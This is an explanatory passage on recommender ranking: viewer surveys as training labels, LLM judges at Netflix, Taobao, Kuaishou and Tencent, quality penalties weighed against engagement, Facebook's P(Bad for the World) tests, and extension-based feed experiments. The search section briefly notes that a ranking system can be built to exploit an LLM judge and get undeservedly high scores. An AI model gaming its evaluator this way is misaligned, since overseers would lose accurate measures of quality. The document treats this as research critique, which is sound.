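These are the results of the 14-day test, with 95% confidence intervals:

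| Measure | Change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | +0.004% to +0.056% |
| Communication activity | +0.052% | +0.013% to +0.091% |
| Rate of likes | +0.169% | +0.069% to +0.269% |
| Rate of skips | −0.188% | −0.273% to −0.103% |
| Reports of content | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | −1.622% to −1.432% |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |
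| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825% | −0.900% to −0.750% |

The paper's table labels these as percentage changes, but its text calls them percentage points. Percentage changes make more sense for a measure such as sessions per user, which is not a percentage. The table includes only statistically significant results, so readers cannot tell how many other measures showed no significant change.

Using the question about returning to demote videos reduced complaints much more than it brought people back. Sessions rose by 0.030%, or about 300 per million, with a confidence interval of 40 to 560, while reports of content fell by more than 1%. Perhaps the demotions removed some videos that annoyed people without changing their habits much in two weeks. The researchers say their results do not establish longer-term value to users. They also did not run the same live test with the other two questions,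 so Worth Your Time might have reduced complaints just as well.

### The question sets the goal

A question about returning unsurprisingly predicts returning better than a question about whether a video was worth watching. That is a reason to prefer the first question only if the platform's goal is to bring people back. Returning is good for the company, which can show more advertisements, and it may be good for the viewer too. But someone who spends every evening on the app and wishes they didn't could honestly answer that they are very likely to return and that the video was barely worth their time. A model trained on the first answer would show them more videos like it, while one trained on the second would show them fewer.

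Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that optimising for the intention to return naturally aligns users' experience, growth and content quality. Their averages moved in the right directions together, but users whose interests conflict with the company's can't be identified from an average. A better test would follow people for several months and ask whether they were happy with how much time they had spent on the platform.

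How survey answers are converted into labels also determines whether a platform looks for videos people rate highly or tries to avoid ones they dislike. Christakopoulou and colleagues at Google grouped three-star answers with one- and two-star answers as unsatisfying. In TikTok's satisfaction survey, people can say that they like a video, dislike it or neither. Yu and colleagues trained their model to predict dislike, which puts "neither" in the same group as "like". A video that everyone finds merely acceptable would therefore count as a failure under Google's labels but not under TikTok's.

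None of these questions covers a video's effects on other people, which is why Facebook has also asked users whether posts were "bad for the world". TikTok asks whether a video is suitable for the platform. Viewers who say no, or only for adults, can then choose a reason, such as the video being sexually suggestive, hateful, violent or uninteresting. This is close to a rater's task, but viewers aren't given definitions of those words.

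TikTok predicts each of these answers separately and adds the predictions to the final ranking score, each with its own weight. Yu and colleagues report that after launch, the rate of "inappropriate" answers fell by 2.06%, reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The decline in reports and dislikes suggests that the model found videos that bothered people, but it doesn't show that viewers' idea of "hateful" matched TikTok's rules.

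### Asking viewers about "AI slop"

On 17 March 2026, YouTube began asking some viewers, "Does this feel like AI slop?" "Slop" is a common insult for low-quality material made with generative AI. The answers range from "not at all" to "extremely". According to The Daily Dot's *YouTube's new prompt asking "does this feel like AI slop?" raises questions* (2026), the question appeared in place of one about whether a video was relevant to a search. Notebookcheck describes another version that asks whether "low-quality AI" was a factor. In January, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had made reducing low-quality AI content a priority for the year.

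The question combines two judgements, whether AI made the video and whether the video is bad. A viewer might choose "not at all" for a careful documentary made with AI or for a lazy video made entirely by hand. The model would receive the same label for both, although only the lazy video is low quality. The word "slop" also invites a negative answer, unlike a neutral phrase such as "made with AI".

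Viewers can judge well whether a video feels like slop to them, but they may not be able to tell how it was made. Constantin (2026) reported concerns about the accuracy of the five-point survey in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. The article focuses on "faceless" channels, whose creators never appear on camera. Some of these creators say that YouTube's campaign against AI slop has reduced the reach of videos they made themselves, but their complaints do not show that the survey caused this. The article also covers YouTube's removal of 16 channels in January, before the survey began.

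Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop* (2026) noted that YouTube had not said how it would use the answers. Some people on social media claimed, without evidence, that Google wanted to use the answers to train its video generator to make less obvious slop. The answers could be used to train either a video generator or a ranking model.

If YouTube uses the survey for ranking, it could ask viewers separately whether a video seemed to be made with AI and whether it was worth watching. To test the answers about AI, it could compare those for videos it knows were made with AI, such as ones made with YouTube's own tools, with those for faceless videos it knows people made by hand. It could have its raters judge effort, since their manual gives them criteria for low-effort AI content and viewers have never seen those criteria.

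## Language models that apply the guidelines in place of raters

A quality model learns what raters mean by "misleading" only from thousands of labelled videos, whereas a large language model can take the guidelines themselves as text. Engineers put the guidelines into the model's instructions, add the transcript of the nurse's video, and ask for a grade and a reason. They call a model used this way an LLM judge.

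An LLM judge and a quality model both get the full transcript, but only the judge can apply a revised guideline the same day, without new labels. Without web search, however, the judge cannot research the nurse's reputation, and its medical knowledge ends with its training data. The guidelines also remain as ambiguous as before, so if Ana and Ben can both find support for opposite grades, a model can too.

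Engineers therefore check the judge against human raters. Experts write the criteria, raters label a reference set, and engineers adjust the judge until its labels match the raters'. The judge then labels items at scale, or its labels train a smaller, faster model. The best-documented judges score narrower questions than whether a video is misleading.

### A worked case at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model judges that score explanations, the short messages telling Netflix members why a title might suit them. A typical message calls a film a heartfelt holiday romance and compares it to one the member has watched. The judges do not score the film or the decision to recommend it. In Netflix's experiments, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these messages a week, too many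 for people to check.

Netflix's writing experts define the criteria and write the labelling guidelines. Raters use these guidelines, and the same text is the first version of the judges' instructions. Three criteria are required, and each has its own judge. Netflix keeps the exact wording of these criteria confidential.

The reference set held about 900 labelled explanations when the online experiments began. Experts wrote some to fail in known ways, a language model wrote others to be borderline, and the rest came from Netflix's own system. Raters failed about 54% of the set and gave a written reason each time. Like the targeted pools used to train quality models, the set contained far more failures than a random sample would.

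Netflix then tunes each judge's instructions in a loop:

1. The judge labels the examples and gives a reason for each label.
2. Software collects the examples on which the judge and the raters gave different labels.
3. Where both failed an explanation, a second model, the meta-judge, compares their reasons and adds any mismatches to the collection.
4. A third model uses the collected errors to rewrite the judge's instructions.
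5. The loop repeats, and Netflix keeps the version that performs best on separate validation examples.

The third step matters because Netflix sends the judge's reason for rejecting an explanation back to the model that wrote it, which then tries again up to three times. Even if the rejection is correct, a wrong reason would lead that model to make the wrong changes. Comparing reasons as well as labels helped the judges catch more bad explanations on two of the three criteria, though on one of those they also rejected more good ones. On the remaining criterion, the original instructions already worked almost as well as they could.

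In the paper, people agreed with the meta-judge on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons. They were checking only whether the two reasons in each pair matched, which is much easier than judging an explanation. For the main judges, the paper reports improvements over the original instructions but no overall rate of agreement.

Netflix dropped any explanation that still failed after three retries, and more than 75% passed. In a five-week test on tens of millions of members, explanations increased viewing of titles new to the member by 0.2% and sessions in which the member found something to play by 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the test doesn't show how much the judges contributed.

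### Keeping judge and raters aligned

Each week during the tests, Netflix drew about 300 new explanations, including some that the judges had dropped, and had at least three raters label each one. The majority label counted as correct. Netflix scored the judge and every individual rater against it, and would raise an alert if the judge fell too far below the average rater:

$$M_{\text{judge}}<\text{mean}(M_{\text{raters}})-2\,\text{sd}(M_{\text{raters}})$$

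Here *M* is a measure such as the share of bad explanations caught, and sd is the standard deviation, or how widely the raters' scores spread. Suppose three raters catch 95%, 85% and 75%. Their mean is 85% and their standard deviation is 10 points, so the alert triggers only if the judge catches less than 65%. A judge could therefore do worse than all three raters without triggering it. However, each rater's own vote helps decide the majority label, which slightly inflates the raters' scores and raises the threshold for the judge.

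Kong and colleagues chose a flexible limit so that a difficult batch, on which people also disagree, would not count against the judge. However, this makes the check weakest where the guidelines are least clear. The judges stayed within the limit every week, including on newly added titles, so Netflix has not yet needed the automatic re-tuning that an alert would trigger.

The raters also noticed problems that an agreement score would miss. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultures. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines and re-tune the judges to match. Netflix also adds the 300 new labels to the examples it uses for tuning.

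Raters and model judges follow the same guidelines, so a revision applies to both. A mistake in the guidelines also affects both, so it will not show up in the agreement score.

### How closely judges agree with people

The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), about a recommendation system for the Chinese shopping app Taobao, compares an untuned language model, Qwen3, with a version trained on human judgements. Both models judged three kinds of text written by language models: descriptions of a shopper's interests, tags for products the shopper might want, and explanations of recommendations.

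| What the judge scored | Accuracy of untuned judge | Accuracy of tuned judge | Accuracy of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tags | 87.4% | 93.1% | about 85% |
| Shoppers' interests | 67.8% | 76.9% | about 65% |
| Explanations | 56.8% | 89.8% | unknown |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, which don't allow the same calculation for explanations. It shows that 87% is a weak result for product tags, because people had approved about 85% of them. On shoppers' interests, the untuned judge approved 98% of the descriptions that people had approved, but also nearly nine in ten of those they had rejected. Tuning reduced the share of rejected descriptions it approved to about four in ten. The RecGPT team considers the tuned judges accurate enough to replace manual evaluation. That is reasonable for tags, but people still need to check the judge's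 work on interests because it misses about four in ten bad descriptions.

The team expects a judge to become outdated as products and standards change. At each major update, experts label recent outputs, and the team retrains the judge if it agrees with the experts much less than before. Netflix checks more often and changes the judge's instructions, while Taobao changes the model itself.

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, had 14 models rate explanations of film recommendations, and had 216 people rate a sample of 100. The models agreed poorly on exact scores, with Krippendorff's alpha never reaching 0.67, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Some models generally gave higher scores than others, but they tended to rank the explanations similarly, and the average rank correlation between pairs of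 models was 0.66. Human raters differ in strictness in much the same way.

People agreed with each other even less, with alphas of only 0.04 to 0.11 depending on the type of explanation. The model closest to the human ratings, a version of Grok, reached an alpha of 0.45 and a rank correlation of 0.41 with them. When people disagree this much about an explanation, there is hardly any human consensus for a model judge to match.

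People and models also shared some weaknesses. Both gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer or harder to read. People's favourite type was written by a model that had been given no facts about the viewer's history or how the recommender worked, so anything it wrote about either was made up. The rating models ranked that type second of five. Wardatzky and colleagues concluded that neither people nor models reliably notice false content in explanations.

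The same study found two problems that platforms would need to watch for when a judge scores recommendations. Each model rated the same films differently depending on the accompanying explanation. One DeepSeek model's average rating ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 out of 5 across the types of explanation. When the researchers allowed a little randomness and repeated each request five times, eight of the 14 models gave identical ratings in fewer than half of the cases.

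### Wrong about films, right about systems

Otero (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, tested a language model as a judge of recommendations. The model received a person's past film ratings, a summary of the person's tastes, or both, and predicted the ratings that person had given to other films. Its predictions were off by 0.6 to 1.1 stars on average, depending on which information it received.

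Otero then ranked a set of recommendation systems twice, once with people's ratings and once with the judge's. The rank correlations were between 0.92 and 1.00, which means that at least 96% of pairs of systems came out in the same order, even though the judge's individual ratings were often wrong by a star.

Both results can hold because a system's score averages over many recommendations. If the judge's errors are independent and typically about one star, the error in an average of *n* ratings is about

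$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

or 0.01 stars for 10,000 ratings. An error that affects everything equally does no harm to the order either. If the judge gives every film half a star too much, all the systems gain half a star.

Errors that favour one type of film do not cancel out, even with more ratings. Suppose the judge overrates famous films by half a star, and 80% of system A's recommendations are famous films, compared with 40% of system B's. A's average rating rises by 0.4 stars and B's by 0.2, so A could score higher than B without being better.

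Otero's experiments give some reason to worry about this. When the judge also rated films that people had not rated, the rank correlations with the original order fell to between 0.77 and 0.82. The new order is not necessarily worse, because the original method counted every unrated film as a bad recommendation, which favours systems that recommend popular films. When the judge was given a summary of each person's tastes, its extra ratings made the results depend less on popularity. But on a collection of only popular books, one of the two quality measures became more closely tied to popularity.

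A judge may therefore be accurate enough to compare two versions of a ranking system but too inaccurate to decide whether to demote a particular video. The nurse's video gets its own score, so the judge's mistakes about other videos don't cancel out its mistake about hers.

### Training smaller models on the judge's answers

Having a large language model judge every video is expensive. At a hypothetical price of one cent per video, ten million videos would cost $100,000. Engineers can instead have the large model score a sample and train a small model to predict those scores, which is called distillation. The training works the same way as it does with raters' labels.

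The small model reproduces the judge's errors and adds its own. If a judge agrees with raters on 90% of yes-or-no labels, and the small model agrees with the judge on 95%, the small model could agree with raters on anything from 85% to 95%. It reaches 95% only if it corrects a mistake every time it differs from the judge. If the two kinds of error are independent, it agrees with raters on 86% of labels, but testing it only against the judge would give a figure of 95%.

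A judge can also choose the training examples. Kuaishou asks people watching live streams why they like or dislike them, and *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026) describes two judges that score the viewers' written reasons. A small judge scores each answer immediately to decide whether the viewer earns a small reward. A slower judge combines six specialised evaluators and a reviewer. On a scale from 1 to 4, the small judge's overall scores differed from experts' by an average of 0.58 before training and 0.35 after it. The slower judge's scores differed from experts' by 0.20, while experts' scores differed from each other's by 0.12.

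The slower judge kept 187,532 of about 1.9 million answers, or 9.8%. Kuaishou used the kept answers to train a model that writes likely reasons for liking or disliking each of ten million streamers. Kuaishou's ranking system uses those reasons as inputs.

### The dispute over search evaluation

Researchers have argued longest about LLM judges in search, where the LLM judges whether a page is useful for a query. Thomas and Craswell, at Microsoft, argued for using LLM judges in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023). They started with careful feedback from real searchers and chose the model and instructions that agreed with it best. The resulting labels were as accurate as those of human labellers, and as useful for identifying the best search systems and the hardest queries. But simple paraphrases of the instructions changed the judge's performance unpredictably,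 so they still wanted high-quality human labels to check it against.

Ian Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) takes the opposite position. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) responds to Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues' large study of UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Bing's judge. Clarke and Dietz showed that a search system built to exploit the judge could get an undeservedly high score, and they simulated what happens when the judge also reorders the results it will later score.

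That second test concerns circularity. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 50 misleading videos out of 1,000, and engineers train a ranking model on its labels. If the model learns to approve the same 50, the judge will count no errors, while a panel of doctors would count 50. A better ranking model that rejected those videos would score lower with the judge, which would count each correct rejection as an error.

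Ratings by people can cause the same problem, as Oard argued about Google and its raters. Relying on one language model may make it worse, because thousands of raters don't all make the same mistakes. A second model is less useful as a check if it is related to the first. Netflix built its judges and its meta-judge on the same family of models, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' errors are probably correlated with the meta-judge's.

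*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an earlier paper whose authors included Clarke and Dietz, offered two possible defences. A judge might need too much computation to be used for ranking, or it might have information that the ranking model lacks. The first defence fails if engineers use the judge to reorder only a handful of candidates, or if they distil it into a smaller model that can apply its preferences in the ranking. The second is stronger, but only for mistakes that the extra information would correct.

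In Kuaishou's system, the slower type of judge selects the answers for training, ranks the trained model's outputs for a further round of training, and scores the final outputs. Kuaishou uses separate copies for these tasks, but copies with the same training can make the same mistakes. Its live tests are more convincing because they measured viewers' responses rather than the judge's scores. Adding the positive reasons raised watch time by 0.99%, and adding the negative ones reduced "hate" feedback by 8.16%.

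The two sides of the debate in search overlap more than the titles of their papers suggest. Soboroff and Craswell both worked on the UMBRELA study that Clarke and Dietz criticised. Thomas later co-wrote a paper on fooling LLMs into labelling a document as relevant, and Soboroff co-wrote one on when assessors should ask LLMs for help. The debate has continued in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), on whether such evaluations are valid, and *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), on whether the models are right for the right reason.

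Thomas and Craswell's approach is compatible with much of the criticism because it keeps people as the standard and uses the judge to extend their work. It becomes circular only if the human labels disappear or nobody refreshes them. To guard against this, a platform could set aside some items for people to label without seeing the judge's answers, and never use those items to tune the judge or train the ranking.

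### When the judge and the business disagree

A judge whose scores match people's can still conflict with what a platform wants to increase. *S-GRec* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Tencent that scores recommended ads on how well they fit the user's long-term interests, developing interests and current situation, and on whether they offer something new. A second stage learns how much each of these criteria matters to each user.

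A strong language model drafted the training labels, and people checked and corrected them. On 1,000 held-out examples, a judge model with four billion parameters gave the same score as the human raters 40% of the time before training and 87% after. Automation bias may explain part of that agreement, because the people started from a model's drafts.

Tencent uses the judge only while training the recommender, which then runs without it. Training also uses a business reward, based on the revenue an ad is expected to bring. For each user, the recommender proposes 16 ads, and the software calculates how far each ad's reward is above or below the group's average. Jiang and colleagues found that in the advertising system, the judge's score and the business reward were both above average or both below it only 49.8% of the time. On public Amazon data, where the "business" reward was based on the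 item the shopper chose next, the figure was 45.4%.

Two unrelated scores would agree about half the time if each were above average as often as below it. The judge's score for an ad was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the ad's business reward was above average. Those figures can't show whether the judge was wrong or whether suitable ads don't earn more.

Adding the two raw rewards together had disastrous results. On Amazon office products, the share of cases in which the shopper's next choice appeared among the top ten recommendations fell from 16.3% to 9.0%. On industrial products it fell from 15.9% to 5.9%. The rewards used different scales, and the judge's overwhelmed the other. S-GRec instead puts both on a common scale and combines them as

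$$A=A_{\text{business}}+\lambda A_{\text{judge}}$$

where $\lambda$ is 0 if the two have opposite signs. If they have the same sign, $\lambda$ is the smaller value divided by the larger, ignoring signs. An ad with a business value of 0.8 and a judge's value of 0.4 gets a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and a total of 1.0. If the judge's value were −0.4, the total would stay at 0.8.

With this rule, the share of successes rose to 16.9% for office products and 16.3% for industrial ones, slightly above the results without a judge. On office products, the system did just as well without the check for opposite signs, as long as the judge's influence was still limited, although Jiang and colleagues consider the check necessary. Scoring only 5% of the training examples achieved at least 99% of the full system's performance, so the method can run with much less computation.

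In a live test on 5% of the advertising traffic in WeChat Channels, Tencent's video service, the value of goods sold rose by 1.19% and dislikes fell by 2.02%. The rule suits a company that wants better-matched ads without risking revenue. It would work badly for borderline content, such as a misleading video that keeps people watching, because it ignores the judge's score whenever that score is below average and the item is good for business.

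## Weighing the quality score against predicted engagement

To demote a misleading video that keeps people watching, a platform has to let quality outweigh some predicted engagement. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty in the value formula:

$$\text{value}=E-wq$$

Here $E$ is predicted engagement, $q$ is the predicted probability that the item is low quality, and $w$ is the weight the company gives to quality. Suppose item A has $E = 0.60$ and $q = 0.7$, while item B has $E = 0.50$ and $q = 0.1$.

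| Weight | Value of A | Value of B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.49 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.48 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | B |

The order changes where the two values are equal:

$$w=\frac{0.60-0.50}{0.7-0.1}\approx 0.17$$

The weight determines how much extra predicted engagement a low-quality video needs to rank equally with a better one. At a weight of 0.2, a video that is certainly low quality needs 0.20 more than one that certainly isn't.

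Predicted engagement varies between viewers, but the quality score is the same for everyone. For a viewer whose predicted engagement with A is 0.90, B would outrank A only if the weight on quality exceeded 0.67. A weight of 0.2 would therefore rank A below B for people who were only mildly interested, but leave it at the top for its keenest fans, who are like the two viewers in 100 who would give a flat-earth video five stars.

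The penalty also depends on accurate probabilities. The video in the earlier example had a miscalibrated score of 0.8 instead of 0.14, so at a weight of 0.2 it would lose 0.16 instead of 0.03.

Besides the weighted engagement predictions, a full ranking formula often has hundreds of terms and adjustments (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, the source for this, summarises a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. Platforms have no agreed method for finding the weights that keep the most users over the long term. Testing each combination of weights would take a large, long experiment, and in past data the effects of ranking are hard to separate from differences between users.

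A platform can also reduce the engagement term instead of adding a penalty. Facebook did this for political posts in 2021, when it stopped ranking them higher for predicted comments and shares. This requires a model to recognise political posts, which is easier than judging quality. But thoughtful political posts lose the boost from comments and shares along with inflammatory ones.

### Demotion and exclusion

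Under a hard exclusion, the platform drops every item whose score is above a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.65, item A disappears from everyone's recommendations, including those of its fans. A video at 0.66 is also dropped, while one at 0.64 receives no penalty. A soft penalty with a weight of 0.2 would instead lower the two videos' ranking scores by 0.132 and 0.128.

Mistakes do less harm under a soft penalty than under exclusion. If the model gives a harmless video a score of 0.7 when it should have 0.1, the video's ranking score drops by an extra 0.12, and viewers who are likely to enjoy it may still see it. Exclusion would hide it from all of them. But once a harmful video is excluded, high predicted engagement can't bring it back.

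YouTube uses both methods. It excludes racy and violent videos from recommendations, and since 2016 it has also excluded videos likely to show minors in risky situations. Tabloid and borderline videos are only demoted. The borderline rule, as YouTube describes it, combines the two methods, since it demotes a video only after the video is classified as borderline, which implies a cutoff.

A cutoff removes the worst items and leaves the order of the others alone, but a very high weight also reorders harmless items. At a weight of 10, two harmless videos with scores of 0.05 and 0.02 would differ in value by 0.3, more than most differences in engagement. Tiny and possibly meaningless differences in the quality score would then determine the order of the whole feed.

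### Facebook's "P(Bad for the World)" experiments

In November 2020, a team at Facebook shared lessons from several ranking tests on the company's internal network. The tests were known as "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. The New York Times reviewed a summary of the tests, and Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported on them in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

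The team began by asking users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be considered "bad for the world", which alarmed some employees. An internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that this was especially true of the 1% or 2% of posts with the highest reach.

The team then trained a survey model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. In early tests this made objectionable posts less visible, but it also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook, which executives watched closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to the summary, and the team tried a different approach.

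In the second experiment, the model demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

The value formula suggests why a weak penalty on many posts might reduce engagement less than a strong penalty on a few. Suppose a user's best harmless post has a value of 0.50, and three "bad" posts have values of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.52. A penalty of 0.45 puts all three below the harmless post. A penalty of 0.05 puts only the third below it, and the loss in predicted engagement is just 0.02. If Facebook's penalty worked like this, it mainly moved posts that were nearly tied with a better post. The most engaging bad posts would have stayed near the top, although the survey had found that widely seen posts were the bigger problem.

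Roose and colleagues do not give the size of the fall in sessions, the length of the tests or the amount of objectionable content that each version removed. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can say how much harm Facebook accepted or how many visits it kept by doing so. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changed the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the people talking to the newspaper had no decision-making authority. His reply does not rule out sessions as one of the reasons, and the internal summary gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying again.

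The survey may not have been neutral. According to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook intended the question to support models for demoting content. Former employees have claimed that the company chose the wording because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, users' answers are weaker independent evidence for a demotion, even though they can make it look more legitimate.

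### More weight for trusted news

In the same month, Facebook also increased the weight of its "news ecosystem quality" (N.E.Q.) scores, which were secret scores it gave news publishers using signals about the quality of their journalism. The scores usually played a minor role in the feed. Mark Zuckerberg agreed to the increase after the presidential election, when employees showed him that false claims about the vote were spreading widely.

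This was one of the emergency measures that Facebook had prepared for a contested election. It made CNN, The New York Times and NPR much more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Facebook already had the scores, so it could make the change within days, without training a new model or hiring more raters.

An N.E.Q. score applies to a whole publisher, unlike P(Bad for the World), which was a prediction about a single post. Increasing the weight on publishers' scores therefore raises a careless CNN article along with a careful one, and does nothing for an accurate report from an unknown website. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for speed in an emergency, but it is harder to justify as a permanent rule.

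Some Facebook employees wanted to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, who ran the company's integrity division, said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent. He also denied that it had shelved other proposals because of political concerns or lower usage, including wider use of its classifier for "hate bait", posts that attract hateful comments. John Hegeman, who oversaw the feed, said Facebook would study the temporary changes even if it reversed them.

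### Why YouTube's watch time could rise

YouTube reported the opposite result after demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos. Watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. In an earlier account cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Goodrow reported that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. The 0.5% is a gain in one account and a loss in the other, so the direction of the eventual change is more certain than its size.

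Facebook saw a similar reversal when it did the opposite and randomly assigned some users to a feed with fewer quality terms in the formula. The most important terms were those against clickbait and ad-heavy websites. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown. After two years, they were less active.

A demotion can shorten visits but make people visit more often. If time per visit falls by 1% but the number of visits rises by 1.5%, total time rises by about 0.5%. Time per visit can fall immediately, whereas people may need weeks to notice that a site wastes less of their time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments that platforms use to decide whether to launch a change typically last one or two weeks, so YouTube's demotion would probably have looked like a mistake in such an experiment.

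Use of Facebook might also have recovered with more time under the first P(Bad for the World) model, but there are reasons to doubt it. Tabloid videos and clickbait often disappoint the people who click on them, so removing them improves those people's next visit. But a post can be bad for the world without disappointing its readers. A partisan who enjoys a false story about discarded ballots has no reason to visit more often once it is gone. The measures also differed, since Facebook's first model reduced the number of visits from the start, and total use could recover only if visits rose.

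YouTube also says it has seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average than other content. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they later say they dislike it. The two platforms may differ, but both claims are hard to check from what users see, because the ranking affects which items they see. If a platform penalises low-quality items, only the most engaging of them reach the top of the feed, so the low-quality items there will be more engaging than low-quality items in general. View counts can mislead in the other direction, because demotion lowers them. YouTube had been demoting borderline content for two years by the time it cited the low average views of flat-earth videos.

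The average also matters less than it seems to, because a value formula compares individual items. Even if most borderline videos bore most viewers, the weight on the quality score determines how the few that don't are ranked.

### Experiments from outside the platforms

Platforms choose which of their own tests to publish. YouTube published its 0.5% figure in a post defending its recommendations, and a newspaper reported Facebook's results. Three research teams have run experiments without a platform's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension, a program that can rearrange or hide posts before the user sees them. Their papers are *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025); *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025, in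 Science); and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Users | Length of the change | Platforms | What the extension did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 742 | Six weeks in 2022 | Facebook, Twitter, YouTube | Hid toxic posts, comments and replies |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | Seven days in 2024 | X | Moved hostile political posts down, or added more of them |
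| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Six months in 2024–25 | Facebook, Reddit, X | Reordered, replaced or added posts in five different ways |

### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used Detoxify, an open-source model that predicts what share of human annotators would call a text toxic. The extension monitored everyone's normal use for two weeks. Then, for 391 of the users, it began hiding any text that scored above 0.3. This was a hard exclusion with a low cutoff, since it hid text even when the model predicted that only a little over three in ten annotators would call it toxic. The extension hid 6.6% of the text that the platforms tried to show, and the average toxicity of what users saw fell by 73%. On YouTube it hid comments but not videos.

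Users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (9% less) and saw 27% fewer ads there. Time on YouTube fell by 0.6 minutes (7%). Time on Twitter did not change significantly, but people visited it 1.4 fewer times a day. What users wrote became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

The users spent an estimated total of about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three platforms, and 1.8 more minutes on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly social media sites such as Reddit. Most of the lost time therefore seems to have moved to other sites, so a platform that acts alone may lose more than it would if its rivals made the same change.

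Less use does not mean people were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they were not paid to do so. Yet there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read posts like the hateful one than similar neutral posts. Profanity had no such effect, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. If a toxicity model gives both posts a high score, it would lead a platform to penalise the profane post, which amuses readers, along with the hateful one, which bothers them.

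### Moving hostile political posts

Piccardi and colleagues moved posts instead of hiding them. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led the team not to remove any posts. The detailed figures below come from the 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

A large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension acted on posts that expressed at least four, which made up about 11% of what participants saw before the change. For one treated group, it moved these posts so far down that people had to scroll through several more batches to reach them, which reduced exposure by 91%. Another treated group saw 23% more of these posts than its control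 group, because the extension inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

The researchers measured feelings towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 points warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more became 2.5 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, but adding and removing the same kind of post had opposite effects, which makes the result more convincing than either effect alone. People who saw fewer hostile posts also rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale while using X, but this difference was gone by the final survey.

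The preprint reports no significant effect on engagement and concludes that any effect would be small, but the study was too short and too small to support that conclusion firmly. People in the group with fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in its control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Neither the 16% fall in likes nor the 38% fall in reposts was statistically significant, so the study could not have detected a change as small as YouTube's 0.5%.

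### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues had far more users and followed them for longer. Two of their co-authors had also worked on the toxicity experiment. They compared a control group with five ranking systems:

- **Uprank Bridging** raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
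- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- **Add News** inserted articles from 95 credible news sources with varied political leanings.

The second system ordered posts by the average of their good qualities minus the average of their bad ones. This value formula had no engagement term, but engagement still mattered because the extension worked on the top 30 to 50 items that each platform had already chosen.

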